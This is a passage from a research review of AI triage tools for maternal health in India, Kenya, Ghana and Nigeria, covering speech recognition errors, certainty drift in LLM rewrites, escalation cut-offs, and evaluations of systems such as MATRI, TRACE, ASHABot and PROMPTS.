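Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight speech recognition systems on 162 recordings of real interviews at an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital. The most accurate system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an error rate of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. In Hindi, Google's speech-to-text service mostly failed by dropping words, while Sarvam, a system built for Indian languages, often added words nobody had said. In triage, a dropped symptom could lead to a missed emergency, and an added one could lead to unnecessary escalation. *Beyond WER* (2026) gives an example in which a patient described only a dull ache in the ankle, but the transcript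 of the noisy recording also included a question about blood in the stool and a statement that the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug.

Sarvam's transcription error rate was 43% for patients without a degree and 38% for graduates. Part of that gap comes from language, because most of the English speakers were graduates and English was easiest to transcribe. The gap was about 2 percentage points among Hindi speakers and about 5 among Kannada speakers, while among English speakers the error rate was slightly higher for graduates. Only three patients had no formal education, so the study provides little evidence about how well such systems work for people who never went to school.

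Speech recognition results are worse for Ghanaian languages. Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested models built for Dagbani, Twi and Ewe on recordings about adolescent health, and found word error rates of 56%, 62% and 64%. The largest source of transcribed speech in these languages is the Bible, which has few of the terms people need to discuss contraception or infections. But only about a fifth of the characters were wrong, so many of the wrong words were close enough to the right ones that an LLM might still interpret them correctly.

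Asking an LLM to repair a transcript can also make it worse. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated consultations in Nigerian English. Correction by Gemini 1.5 Pro cut the error rate of a weak transcription system from 24.1% to 21.0%, but raised the error rate of Gemini's own transcripts from 10.2% to 12.9%. Before any correction, the six systems they tested got 23.8% of medical terms wrong in the Nigerian recordings and 4.5% in American ones. Newer systems trained on African speech do better. In Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues' *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a model from the Nigerian company Intron Health, which also created the benchmark, had an error rate of 18% on Nigerian medical conversations, compared with 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

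The word error rate is a poor guide to how dangerous a transcription error is. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding", which gets one word in five wrong but reverses the meaning. For the study, two clinicians judged whether each of 298 transcription errors from English-language consultations would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Neither the word error rate nor the other standard measures matched their judgements well.

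The error rate can also overstate how often a system makes errors that matter. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) measured an 84% error rate for one system on Hindi recordings. The rate fell to 6% when they ignored differences that an LLM judged harmless, such as alternative spellings of a name.

Dalmia and colleagues built a phone agent that asks questions in Hindi and fills in an enrolment form for maternal care. They are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit. For a separate test, the researchers assembled 960 simulated calls from scripted answers that five women recorded with background noise, at different speeds and distances from the microphone. GPT-5.5 filled in 99.95% of the form's fields correctly with perfect transcripts, and between 85% and 90% with transcripts from three speech recognition systems.

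The worst combination of models lost 41 points, but the same LLM lost only 9 with a different speech recogniser, so an operator has to test the whole chain. The form asks how many months pregnant the caller is, and a wrong answer could mislead triage months later if the assistant relies on her stored profile.

Speech recognition is particularly weak on short answers. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's account of a phone-based clinical assistant, describes software transcribing the Spanish "sí" ("yes") as the letter "C", which can lead to a wrong clinical confirmation. Many questions about danger signs need only a yes or no, so a service could repeat the answer to the caller and ask her to press a key to confirm it. The evidence on keypads is mixed. Dalmia and colleagues cite one study in which users preferred keys to poor speech recognition, and another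 in which a well-designed speech system helped people with low literacy complete more tasks than keys did.

### Rewriting tends to add certainty

Once the assistant has an answer, an LLM may rewrite it to make it shorter or plainer. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often such rewriting changes how sure a text sounds. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

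δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. The researchers showed GPT-5.4-mini the original and the rewrite together and asked which sounded more certain, then asked again with the order reversed. If the model chose the original once and the rewrite once, they counted the pair as a tie.

This judge was compared with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. Its judgements correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. People agreed with each other only weakly, so the same sentence can sound firmer to one reader than to another.

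The medical texts were 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or a similar marker. Five models paraphrased each sentence and rewrote it in plain language for a patient. The last column shows the ratio of how often the model raised certainty to how often it lowered it, averaged over both tasks.

| Model | Certainty changed in paraphrase | Certainty changed in plain-language version | Raised ÷ lowered |
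|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 26.0% | 0.6 |

Four of the five models changed certainty less often when writing for patients, which is encouraging because that task is closest to a health assistant's. Models changed certainty far more often in scientific findings, in up to 75% of cases when they rewrote the findings as news. Larger models were not consistently better. On medical paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 27.4% of cases, almost as often as the much smaller Haiku.

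These changes can accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences and then kept paraphrasing its own versions, 20% were more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain did not grow in the same way. An assistant that drafts, simplifies, shortens and translates a reply also rewrites it several times, but Belem and colleagues tested only repeated paraphrasing in English. Their results do not show how often translation into Swahili or Bengali preserves a hedge.

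When a message loses a word like "probably" or "can", the harm depends on which sentence lost it. If "this is probably normal" becomes "this is normal", a sick woman may stay at home. If "can mean dangerous high blood pressure" becomes "means dangerous high blood pressure", she is frightened but still gets her blood pressure checked.

Prompting helped only partly, and Belem and colleagues tested it only on scientific text. When they told the models to preserve the original's meaning and certainty and to invent nothing, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, but a single message could still overstate or understate it. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word, which operators might do to get consistent replies, increased distortion.

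A more direct safeguard is to compare each final message with the first draft and reject the message if its certainty has changed. Prewritten sentences avoid the problem, as long as no model rewrites them afterwards.

### Hearing instead of reading

Listeners have to remember what a message said because they can't look back at it as readers can. No published study seems to have tested how people with low literacy, or users of health voice services in general, understand spoken uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from weather forecasts.

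In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to manage a road maintenance company. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them before a freeze cost $3,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above one third. Each person made 12 decisions from forecasts in speech, text or charts. In the first experiment, with 109 people, those who heard the forecasts trusted them most but more often left the roads unsalted when they should have been salted. In the second, with 396 people, participants again trusted speech more than charts, but speech did not lead to riskier decisions.

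*Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 218 American adults, found the opposite pattern, with speech leading to riskier decisions but not to more trust. The evidence that speech makes people take more risks is therefore weak. If the effect is real and carries over to health, some women who should go to a clinic would be more likely to stay at home after a call than after a text.

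Tone may also contradict the words. Stokes and colleagues review research showing that people hear more confidence in speech that is faster, has fewer pauses and ends on a falling pitch, and that the same cues work in synthetic voices. A synthetic voice could therefore read "this may be serious" in a tone that suggests no doubt. But when Stokes and colleagues slowed the numbers and hedges in spoken weather forecasts, lowered their pitch and added short delays, listeners' decisions hardly changed. Adding hedges such as "might" and "could potentially" made no clear difference either, perhaps because every forecast already gave a range of temperatures.

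Some synthetic voices also sound wrong to native speakers. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* reports that users of an Indian veterinary assistant compared its Tamil to "foreign Tamil spoken on BBC Radio". In Ghana, 50 people tried a voice app that answered questions about adolescent health in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Only 58% rated its speech good or excellent, and Moore and colleagues report that it stretched some Twi vowels. A service that plays fixed messages can record a native speaker reading them instead.

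Listeners probably forget a qualifier more easily at the end of a message than at the start, but this also seems untested. Stokes and colleagues cite a study in which people remembered more of a short paragraph when they heard it and more of a long passage when they read it. This favours short messages that put the condition before the instruction. A woman who hears "you can rest at home unless your sight blurs" may stop listening after "home", whereas "if your sight blurs, go to a clinic at once" puts the warning first.

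A voice service should probably repeat the instruction without waiting for the caller to ask, because callers may not use a replay option. In the forecast experiments, people could listen to the audio as often as they liked, but they played it only once in 72% of trials in the first experiment and 79% in the second.

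## When should the assistant answer, ask a question or escalate?

When a woman's message arrives intact, the assistant can answer it, ask her a question or escalate. The choice depends on how likely an emergency is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Any service that escalates only some messages already has a cut-off, even if nobody has written it down.

### The cut-off for escalation

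Let p be the chance that a message describes an emergency. Let C_miss be the harm of missing an emergency and C_false the harm of a false alarm (an over-escalation). Treating the message as routine carries an expected harm of p × C_miss, and escalating it carries (1 − p) × C_false. The assistant should therefore escalate when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, or p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The cut-off is about 9% if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, 5% (1/21) if it is 20 times as bad, and 1% if it is 100 times as bad. Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat someone whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025), C_false is the loss to a healthy patient who is treated, and C_miss is the benefit a sick patient loses by going untreated.

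C_false depends on the kind of escalation. A handover takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, while a referral may take a family's whole day and its only bus fare. If missing an emergency is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary handover but only 10 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the assistant should hand over when the chance of an emergency reaches 0.5% and refer when it reaches 9%. A message with a 3% chance of being an emergency should go to a nurse, who can find out more before anyone travels.

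An operator could ask experienced clinicians to name the cut-off directly, but evidence from tuberculosis (TB) suggests that they would set it too high. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of how likely TB must be before doctors treat it without a positive test. In Rwanda, 28 health professionals put the figure at 52.5%, but their own estimates of the harms implied 2.8%, or 11.9% with cost and regret included. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the intuitive figure was 25% and the calculated figures were between 2% and 6%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by untreated TB.

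These percentages do not apply to blood pressure checks, because an unnecessary check does far less harm than unnecessary tuberculosis drugs. The gap between intuition and calculation may well exist there too. It is probably better to ask clinicians how many unnecessary trips they would accept to catch one emergency, because their answer is the ratio C_miss / C_false.

### When a question is worth asking

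Böttcher and Felder's formulas for medical tests also show when to ask a clarifying question, because a question works like a cheap and rather inaccurate test. Let r be the share of emergencies in which the answer points to danger, f the share of other cases in which it does, and k the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking is the best choice when p lies between these two limits:

- lower limit: (f × C_false + k) / (f × C_false + r × C_miss)
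- upper limit: ((1 − f) × C_false − k) / ((1 − f) × C_false + (1 − r) × C_miss)

Below the lower limit, even a worrying answer would not make the question worth asking. Above the upper limit, the assistant should escalate at once, because even a reassuring answer would not be enough to change that decision. A woman who reports "I am bleeding heavily" is far above the upper limit. The assistant can still ask where she is or who is with her, but only after telling her to go for care.

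The choice can be close, as in the invented example of the 960 women who text about a headache and swollen feet without mentioning their sight. Of these, 66 have dangerously high blood pressure, including 30 of the 60 whose sight is blurred. Suppose that they write in the evening, that the choice is between hospital tonight and a clinic tomorrow morning, and that missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

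| What the assistant does | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nobody tonight | 66 | 0 | 1,320 |
| Sends everyone tonight | 0 | 894 | 894 |
| Asks about sight and sends those who say yes | 36 | 30 | 750 |

Asking gives the best result, but it is better than sending everyone by the equivalent of only 0.15 false alarms per woman. If the burden of asking is greater than that, the assistant should skip the question and send them all. It should also skip it if a miss is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm, because the harm of missing the 36 women whose sight is normal then outweighs the trips saved. The formula gives the same answer. If the question adds no burden, asking is best for any p between 0.4% and 8.1%, and p is 6.9% for these women.

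Much research on follow-up questions aims to improve diagnosis, not triage. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists possible diagnoses and then chooses questions to reduce the uncertainty between them, which substantially improved its diagnostic accuracy. For triage, a question that distinguishes migraine from tension headache doesn't help if the woman needs a blood pressure check either way.

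### Do LLMs ask the right questions?

By default, LLMs tend to give advice before they ask questions. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that start with a vague message and become more worrying. One patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and later mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped shot, which suggests a dangerous complication of diabetes. In July, they tested the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

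In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave home care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exception was chest pain, for which all three models began with emergency warnings and questions. The problem was worst when the opening message sounded harmless, such as one about swollen feet.

Hua and colleagues then told the models to begin with the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case was. None of the 12 runs still gave early home-care advice, but the models did not always ask the right questions. In a further test, another LLM played the patient and revealed facts only when asked. Diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The models did better with a sore calf, learning in all six runs about the long car ride that made a blood clot more likely.

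These are very small numbers from English messages, with one run for each combination. They suggest that "ask first" changes the order of a reply more reliably than its content. An operator that needs the assistant to ask every woman with a headache about her sight should have clinicians write that question into the system.

### When no reply comes

Many women may never answer the assistant's question. Nordberg, Kaguiri and colleagues (2024), in *The use, adherence, and evaluation of interactive text-messaging among women*, followed 299 Kenyan women with HIV who received a weekly text, "Mambo?" ("How are you?"), from their first antenatal visit until two years after the birth. The women were asked to reply within 48 hours, saying whether they were okay or had a problem. They left 51% of the 31,638 messages unanswered, and the unanswered share rose from 36% in the first month to 62% in the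 28th.

Health workers phoned women who had not replied, but in 54% of cases nobody picked up. Other women had been busy or had forgotten, or their phone was off, broken or with someone else. Women educated beyond secondary school were much less likely to ignore most of the messages than women with primary schooling or less, so not replying is more common among women with low literacy.

A woman who has just written about a headache has more reason to answer than one who receives the same greeting every Monday, so the share who don't answer a clarifying question is probably below 51%. Flat batteries and borrowed phones can prevent either reply, though. The rule for handling silence matters more here than the question. If half of the 960 women did not reply and the assistant treated silence as "no", the total harm would be 1,035, which is worse than sending everyone to hospital without asking.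 If it sent the silent half to hospital, the total would be 822, which is better than sending everyone.

A follow-up message cannot reach a phone that is switched off, so the first message should say what to do even if the person never replies. It can replace the question with a conditional instruction: "If your sight is blurred or the headache is severe, go to hospital now. If not, have your blood pressure checked tomorrow morning." At 130 characters, this fits in one SMS. However, the service never learns the answer, so it cannot send a nurse to a woman with blurred sight.

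A question can help even a woman who does not reply, by telling her which symptoms matter. Jones, Kimenju and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, tested this with 901 women in Kenya who had just given birth. In the first days after going home, three of the four groups received yes-or-no questions about danger signs, and any woman who reported a symptom received a message urging her to visit the hospital. Eight weeks later, 63% of the women who had received the questions could name a danger sign, compared with 52% of the others. Among women who had experienced a danger sign, 52% of those who had received the questions had sought care, compared with 28% of those who had not.

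That last comparison is based on about 90 women. The researchers reached only 511 of the 901 for the final survey, and they moved women who did not remember any messages into the control group, which weakens the randomisation. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### MATRI: rules before the model writes, and a check afterwards

MATRI, the WhatsApp assistant for maternal health in India, does not ask a question before it decides. It processes each message in five steps:

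1. Software works out whether the message concerns pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a newborn. It uses the service's records if they include this, and otherwise looks for phrases such as "months pregnant". If it finds none, it assumes pregnancy.
2. Fixed rules search for explicit signs of danger. Emergencies include heavy bleeding, seizures and threats of suicide, while less movement by the baby calls for care the same day.
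3. If no rule applies, the software translates the message into English and scores how similar its meaning is to 22 standard descriptions of emergency symptoms. A score of at least 0.50 counts as an emergency, and one of at least 0.30 as a same-day case.
4. In an emergency, the user receives only a message that experts wrote in advance. Other messages go to an LLM, which writes an answer from vetted guidelines. Same-day cases get both, with the experts' text first.
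5. The LLM must begin its draft with a label for urgency. If the label signals an emergency, the experts' message replaces the draft.

The scores in step 3 measure similarity, not probability, so a score of 0.30 does not mean a 30% chance of an emergency. To apply the cost formula, the operator would have to measure what share of messages at each score turn out to be emergencies. The rules in step 2 ignore a danger phrase if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it, so that "no heavy bleeding" does not trigger them. As described, they would also miss "I am not well, heavy bleeding since morning", although the later steps could still catch it.

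*MATRI* reports a test on 450 messages, which the researchers generated in English, Hindi and Assamese from 150 patient profiles that clinical partners had written and labelled. MATRI escalated 239 of the 270 messages that called for care the same day or at once, so its recall, the share of urgent messages it escalated, was 88.5%. It also escalated 24 of the 180 routine messages, so its precision, the share of escalated messages that were urgent, was 90.9%.

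Recall was 97% for immediate emergencies and 80% for same-day cases, which accounted for 27 of the 31 misses. The 97% includes 14 women whom MATRI advised to seek care that day when they needed it immediately, so only 117 of the 135 immediate emergencies (87%) received the right level of urgency. Recall was lowest in Assamese, at 85.6%, compared with 91.1% in English.

The last step, the LLM's own label, produced 160 of the 263 escalations, and the rules and similarity scores produced the other 103. The first three steps alone would have missed many more emergencies. The test used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, and a newer LLM would probably label messages better.

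The researchers also ran a randomised pilot on an existing WhatsApp service. From late February, they assigned 14,961 users to MATRI and 15,038 to the older system, which matched questions to prepared answers. In the first two weeks, the MATRI group sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages (1.14 per user, compared with 0.73). They also sent 1.58 times as many messages about a specific symptom and 1.74 times as many that included personal details.

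More messages about symptoms give the assistant more chances to catch an emergency, but they also make more work for whoever receives the escalations. The pilot did not measure whether anyone's health improved. In both groups, nearly four in five users sent nothing of substance in those two weeks, so triage could not help them.

### Why most alarms can be false

MATRI's 90.9% precision depends on the mix of messages in the test, 60% of which described emergencies. Real users mostly ask about food, sleep and appointments. Suppose that 70 messages in 1,000 are emergencies and that MATRI's error rates stay the same. It would then catch 62 emergencies (88.5% of 70), miss 8 and raise 124 false alarms (13.3% of 930). Only 62 of its 186 alarms, or one in three, would be real. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

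| Emergencies per 1,000 messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (as in the test) | 531 | 69 | 53 | 91% |
| 150 | 133 | 17 | 113 | 54% |
| 70 | 62 | 8 | 124 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 132 | 6% |

A flagged message has a 33% chance of being an emergency and an unflagged one about 1%, so escalating only the flagged messages is correct with a 5% cut-off. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this triage causes harm equal to 284 false alarms per 1,000 messages, compared with 930 for escalating everything and 1,400 for escalating nothing. The operator could also lower the similarity scores that trigger an escalation, which would be worthwhile as long as it added fewer than 20 false alarms for each extra emergency caught.

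The calculation assumes that every false alarm does equal harm, which is unlikely to stay true. Unnecessary trips can make women hesitate the next time, and nurses who find that most flagged messages are routine may read them less carefully. The error rates may also be higher in practice, because the test messages came from complete patient profiles.

The share of questions that are emergencies differs between services. Of 781 real questions from MATRI's partner platform, the triage step answered 17 (about 2%) with an expert-written message. Three experts reviewed all 17 and judged 15 correct, including all four emergencies. The review did not cover the other 764 questions, so it could not measure how many of them were emergencies.

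### TRACE: the model extracts and the clinicians' rules decide

TRACE, a triage system at the Indian nonprofit Noora Health, is built to be easy to correct. Noora's nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly from families who have recently been in hospital. Software flags possible emergencies for the nurses but sends nothing to patients. In the earlier version, an LLM read each message with a list of danger signs, decided whether it was an emergency and gave its reasons. Nobody had time to read the reasons for thousands of messages, and every change to the prompt required retesting the whole system.

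TRACE uses one LLM call to translate the message into English and another to pick out symptoms and context, such as the trimester. The symptoms come from a list of 184 that clinicians compiled, along with 745 ways patients describe them, such as "bleeding ho rahi hai" for vaginal bleeding. Ordinary software then applies 231 rules that clinicians wrote. Of these, 141 depend only on the symptom, such as a seizure, and the other 90 also need a second fact. For example, reduced movement by the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

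*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* compares the two versions and a third in which the LLM applied the clinicians' rules itself. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 427 real messages, of which 147 were emergencies. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Emergencies caught, of 147 | False alarms, of 280 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
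| LLM with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 | 0.565 | 0.654 |
| LLM applying the clinicians' rules | 123 | 87 | 0.837 | 0.586 |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 | 0.810 | 0.620 |

Most of the gain came from writing the rules down. The LLM that applied the rules itself caught four more emergencies than TRACE and raised 14 more false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, TRACE is the worse choice whenever missing an emergency is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. TRACE costs about one and a half times as much per call as the LLM with the rules, but both cost less than a tenth of a US cent.

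TRACE also lets staff trace a mistake to its source and correct it. It missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women already registered as high-risk, so clinicians needed to widen the rule. It raised a false alarm over a question about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs because the LLM had mistakenly recorded the mother as short of breath, an error engineers needed to fix. Clinicians can change rules without editing the prompt, and they have added 48 rules since the system went live in June.

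By the time of the report, TRACE had triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 (18.7%). Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged cases as over-escalations, compared with 38% in the test. TRACE may have improved, but busy nurses may also have left doubtful flags uncorrected, and Noora has not yet checked their corrections. Nurses reported no increase in missed emergencies, but this is weak reassurance because they could only report the misses they noticed. The test is also limited because the two clinicians who labelled its messages agreed on only 83% of them.

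TRACE does not ask for missing facts, although Noora trains its nurses to do so. This matters most for the 90 rules that need a second fact. For example, burning urination during pregnancy counts as an emergency if the woman also has a fever. If she doesn't mention a fever, the rules treat her as not having one.

The assistant could use the same rules to decide what to ask. If a message meets one of a rule's two conditions but leaves the other unknown, the assistant could ask about the other, for example "Do you have a fever?", because the answer would change the decision. Most other questions would not be worth sending. Clinicians would have approved every question in advance, so the assistant would not rely on an LLM to think of them. Noora does not report trying this.

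### ASHABot: passing on what the system cannot answer

MATRI and TRACE escalate messages that sound dangerous, while ASHABot escalates questions it cannot answer. Community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, send it questions in Hindi on WhatsApp by text or voice. GPT-4 answers from a collection of approved documents. If the documents do not contain the answer, the bot replies that it does not know and sends the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs. Once at least three of them agree, the bot combines their replies into one answer.

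In a pilot with 374 questions, the bot declined to answer 75 and gave 9 wrong answers, about 3% of those it attempted. Errors in translation and transcription caused many of the refusals. In one, the software translated "ASHA" as "hope". So the developers began showing users the transcript whenever the bot could not answer a spoken question, so that users could rephrase it before a nurse had to step in.

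*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) followed 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives for 107 days. The ASHAs trusted the bot partly because it admitted when it did not know. The nurse-midwives agreed on answers to only 19 of the 264 clinical questions it declined. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found out elsewhere. The nurse-midwives ignored most requests and sent nothing after 5 p.m., and some worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for what they said. Microsoft, whose researchers helped to build the bot, later reported in *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* that answers come back "within hours" and that 869 ASHAs have joined.

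A health worker with a question about a contraceptive injection can wait two days for an answer, but a pregnant woman with a severe headache can't, and a model may be quite confident in its answer to her. A service for patients therefore needs to check for danger before it checks the model's confidence, and it should keep urgent messages in a separate queue from unanswered ones. The Kenyan service PROMPTS has sorted its queue by urgency since 2022, using a risk score that Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*.

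## What happens after escalation, and do people reach care sooner?

An escalation helps a woman only if somebody responds to it, she can travel, and the clinic she reaches can treat her. PROMPTS, the Kenyan SMS service that advised Veronica Kavindu, handles far more messages than MATRI or TRACE, and researchers have run a large randomised trial of it. That trial, like those of similar programmes in Kenya and India, mainly measured whether women sought care at all. None of them measured how soon a woman with an urgent symptom reached a clinic.

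### From a flagged message to a phone call

Women join PROMPTS for free at public clinics. NPR reported in September 2026 that the service covers 24 of Kenya's 47 counties and that its operator, the nonprofit Jacaranda Health, receives about 15,000 questions a day. Software labels each question by topic and priority and answers the routine ones. According to Alramamneh, in *Technology in support of maternity*, the software began in 2019 by choosing from replies that staff had written, and Jacaranda completed an LLM-based version in 2024.

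The software flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent and passes them to a special queue without answering them. A nurse picks up the message, looks at the woman's earlier questions and phones her. The most common alerts are for bleeding, reduced movement by the baby, fever, and jaundice in newborns. Alramamneh describes a woman seven months pregnant who had been losing a lot of blood for three days. The woman told the support worker who phoned her that she had thought it was normal.

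Nurses may also phone again after a referral. Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* describes two users who received such calls. Veronicah Nyiva had a piercing headache, fever and bleeding after giving birth, and lived two hours from the nearest hospital by public transport. Edna Chizi was nine months pregnant and could no longer feel her baby move. PROMPTS told both to go to hospital, and nurses then phoned to make sure they had received treatment. These are success stories published by a funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, so they illustrate how the service is meant to work but don't show how often it works that way.

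Jacaranda Health says on its website that 85% of the women it flags with a danger sign go to hospital. It does not explain how it counted them. There is also no comparison group, which matters because many women who are bleeding would go to hospital without a phone call.

The accuracy of the sorting is also hard to judge. Jacaranda's technology director told Hamilton that the software classifies the type and urgency of questions with 90–93% accuracy. But if 7% of messages are urgent, software that labelled every message routine would be 93% accurate on urgency and miss every urgent message. The operator would need to publish the software's recall, the share of urgent messages it labels as urgent. Alramamneh reports another estimate from Jacaranda, that the program makes errors in 30% of cases, but this probably covers the quality of replies as well as the sorting.

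### 15,000 questions and 18 nurses

PROMPTS employs 18 nurses, who work around the clock, so each would have more than 800 questions a day if the software answered none. The share of questions the software answers has varied. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, put it at roughly 86%, while Hamilton's later account puts it at about 70%, with the rest going to about a dozen nurses. At 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, that left each of those nurses at least 250 messages a day, even with no days off, or less than two minutes per message in an eight-hour shift.

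Urgent messages alone are a substantial load. At 7% of 15,000, there are about 1,050 a day, or 44 an hour. If the 18 nurses each work 40 hours a week, about four are on duty at any time. How long an urgent message waits depends on how close these four are to their limit. Under the standard formula for queues,

average wait = B / (n × m − a)

where n is the number of nurses on duty, m the number of cases one nurse can handle in an hour, a the number of urgent messages arriving in an hour, and B the chance that all the nurses are busy. As an illustration, suppose that the four nurses handle only urgent messages, that each case takes four minutes on average, and that messages arrive at random but at the same average rate day and night.

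| Share flagged as urgent | Urgent messages a day | Nurses' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 750 | 52% | 24 seconds |
| 7% | 1,050 | 73% | 1.8 minutes |
| 9% | 1,350 | 94% | 14 minutes |
| 10% | 1,500 | over 100% | grows without limit |

Two more flags in every 100 messages would lengthen the wait about eightfold. An operator that lowers its cut-off to catch more emergencies can therefore delay help for all of them, unless it hires more nurses or ranks the queue by severity. Real waits could be longer than in the table, because the nurses also answer other questions and check the software's replies, and because women probably send more messages at some hours than others. They could be shorter if several flagged messages come from the same woman. Vatsa and colleagues, relying on the operator's own documents, give a response time of within one minute for high-priority cases.

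Nurses also raise the cost. The trial report cites Jacaranda's estimate of 74 US cents per woman for her whole time on the service. *Jacaranda Health* (2025), a page by the Mulago Foundation, another funder, gives a cost of about $2.50 per mother, of which Kenyan counties pay 10%, and a target of $1.50 for 2026. The two estimates may not cover the same costs. At $2.50, the service would cost about $1.75 million a year for its estimated 700,000 annual users, or less than $5 for each message it flags as urgent.

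### The PROMPTS trial

Vatsa and colleagues randomly assigned 40 health facilities in eight counties to offer pregnant women either PROMPTS or only the usual care. They recruited 6,139 women in November and December 2021. Interviewers phoned them late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth, and reached about nine in ten each time. In the facilities that offered the service, 85% of women reported receiving its messages, compared with 9% in the other facilities, since women there could join on their own.

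The researchers combined the answers into six scores and measured differences in standard deviations. An effect of 0.08 would move a woman from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile.

| Score | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Example: usual care → PROMPTS offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.12 | Questions on danger signs in pregnancy answered correctly: 67% → 71% |
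| Preparation for birth | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 | Preparations made: 1.33 → 1.49 |
| Routine care | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 | Recommended check-ups after birth: 41% → 48% |
| Care for danger signs | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.08 | Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy: 54% → 56% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.12 | Often talked or sang to the baby: 82% → 88% |
| Content of check-ups after birth | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | Mother had a physical examination: 54% → 61% |

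Care for danger signs is the score closest to escalation, and the only one without a statistically significant effect, though its confidence interval still includes an effect as large as the one on knowledge. Within this score, the share of women who sought care for their own danger signs after the birth rose by 2.1 percentage points from about 14%, a statistically significant increase. The effects on care for danger signs in pregnancy and in newborns were not statistically significant.

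An overall average like this can hide the benefit of a useful handover service. Suppose 5 women in 100 have an emergency they would have ignored, and a nurse's phone call gets 2 of them to hospital. That would be an excellent result, but the survey would show care-seeking rising by only 2 percentage points. Across 700,000 users a year, that rise would mean about 14,000 more women seeking care. We cannot tell from the trial whether the calls caused any of the increase, because it tested scheduled messages, appointment reminders and answers to questions as a single package.

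The trial's only result on timing is that the share of women who arrived at a facility less than two hours before giving birth fell from 25% to 22%. This outcome was exploratory, and the change was no longer significant at the 5% level once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Labour is also a poor proxy for a headache, because a woman in labour already expects to travel to a facility.

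The women in the trial faced fewer obstacles than many women a health line hopes to reach. Interviewers recruited them at clinics, 95% could read English or Swahili without difficulty, and the average trip to the facility took 24 minutes. PROMPTS had no audio at the time, so the trial provides almost no evidence about women who cannot read. It also ended in August 2022, before the service used an LLM to write replies. The LLM's replies may be more helpful than the prewritten ones, or wrong in ways that those were not.

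Women reported all the outcomes to interviewers, and someone who has received texts about attending four antenatal visits may be more inclined to report four. Vatsa and colleagues found that the gains in visits were concentrated at or just above the numbers recommended in the national guidelines. Effective reminders could explain this pattern, but so could women repeating the advice they had read.

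### When nurses answer the texts
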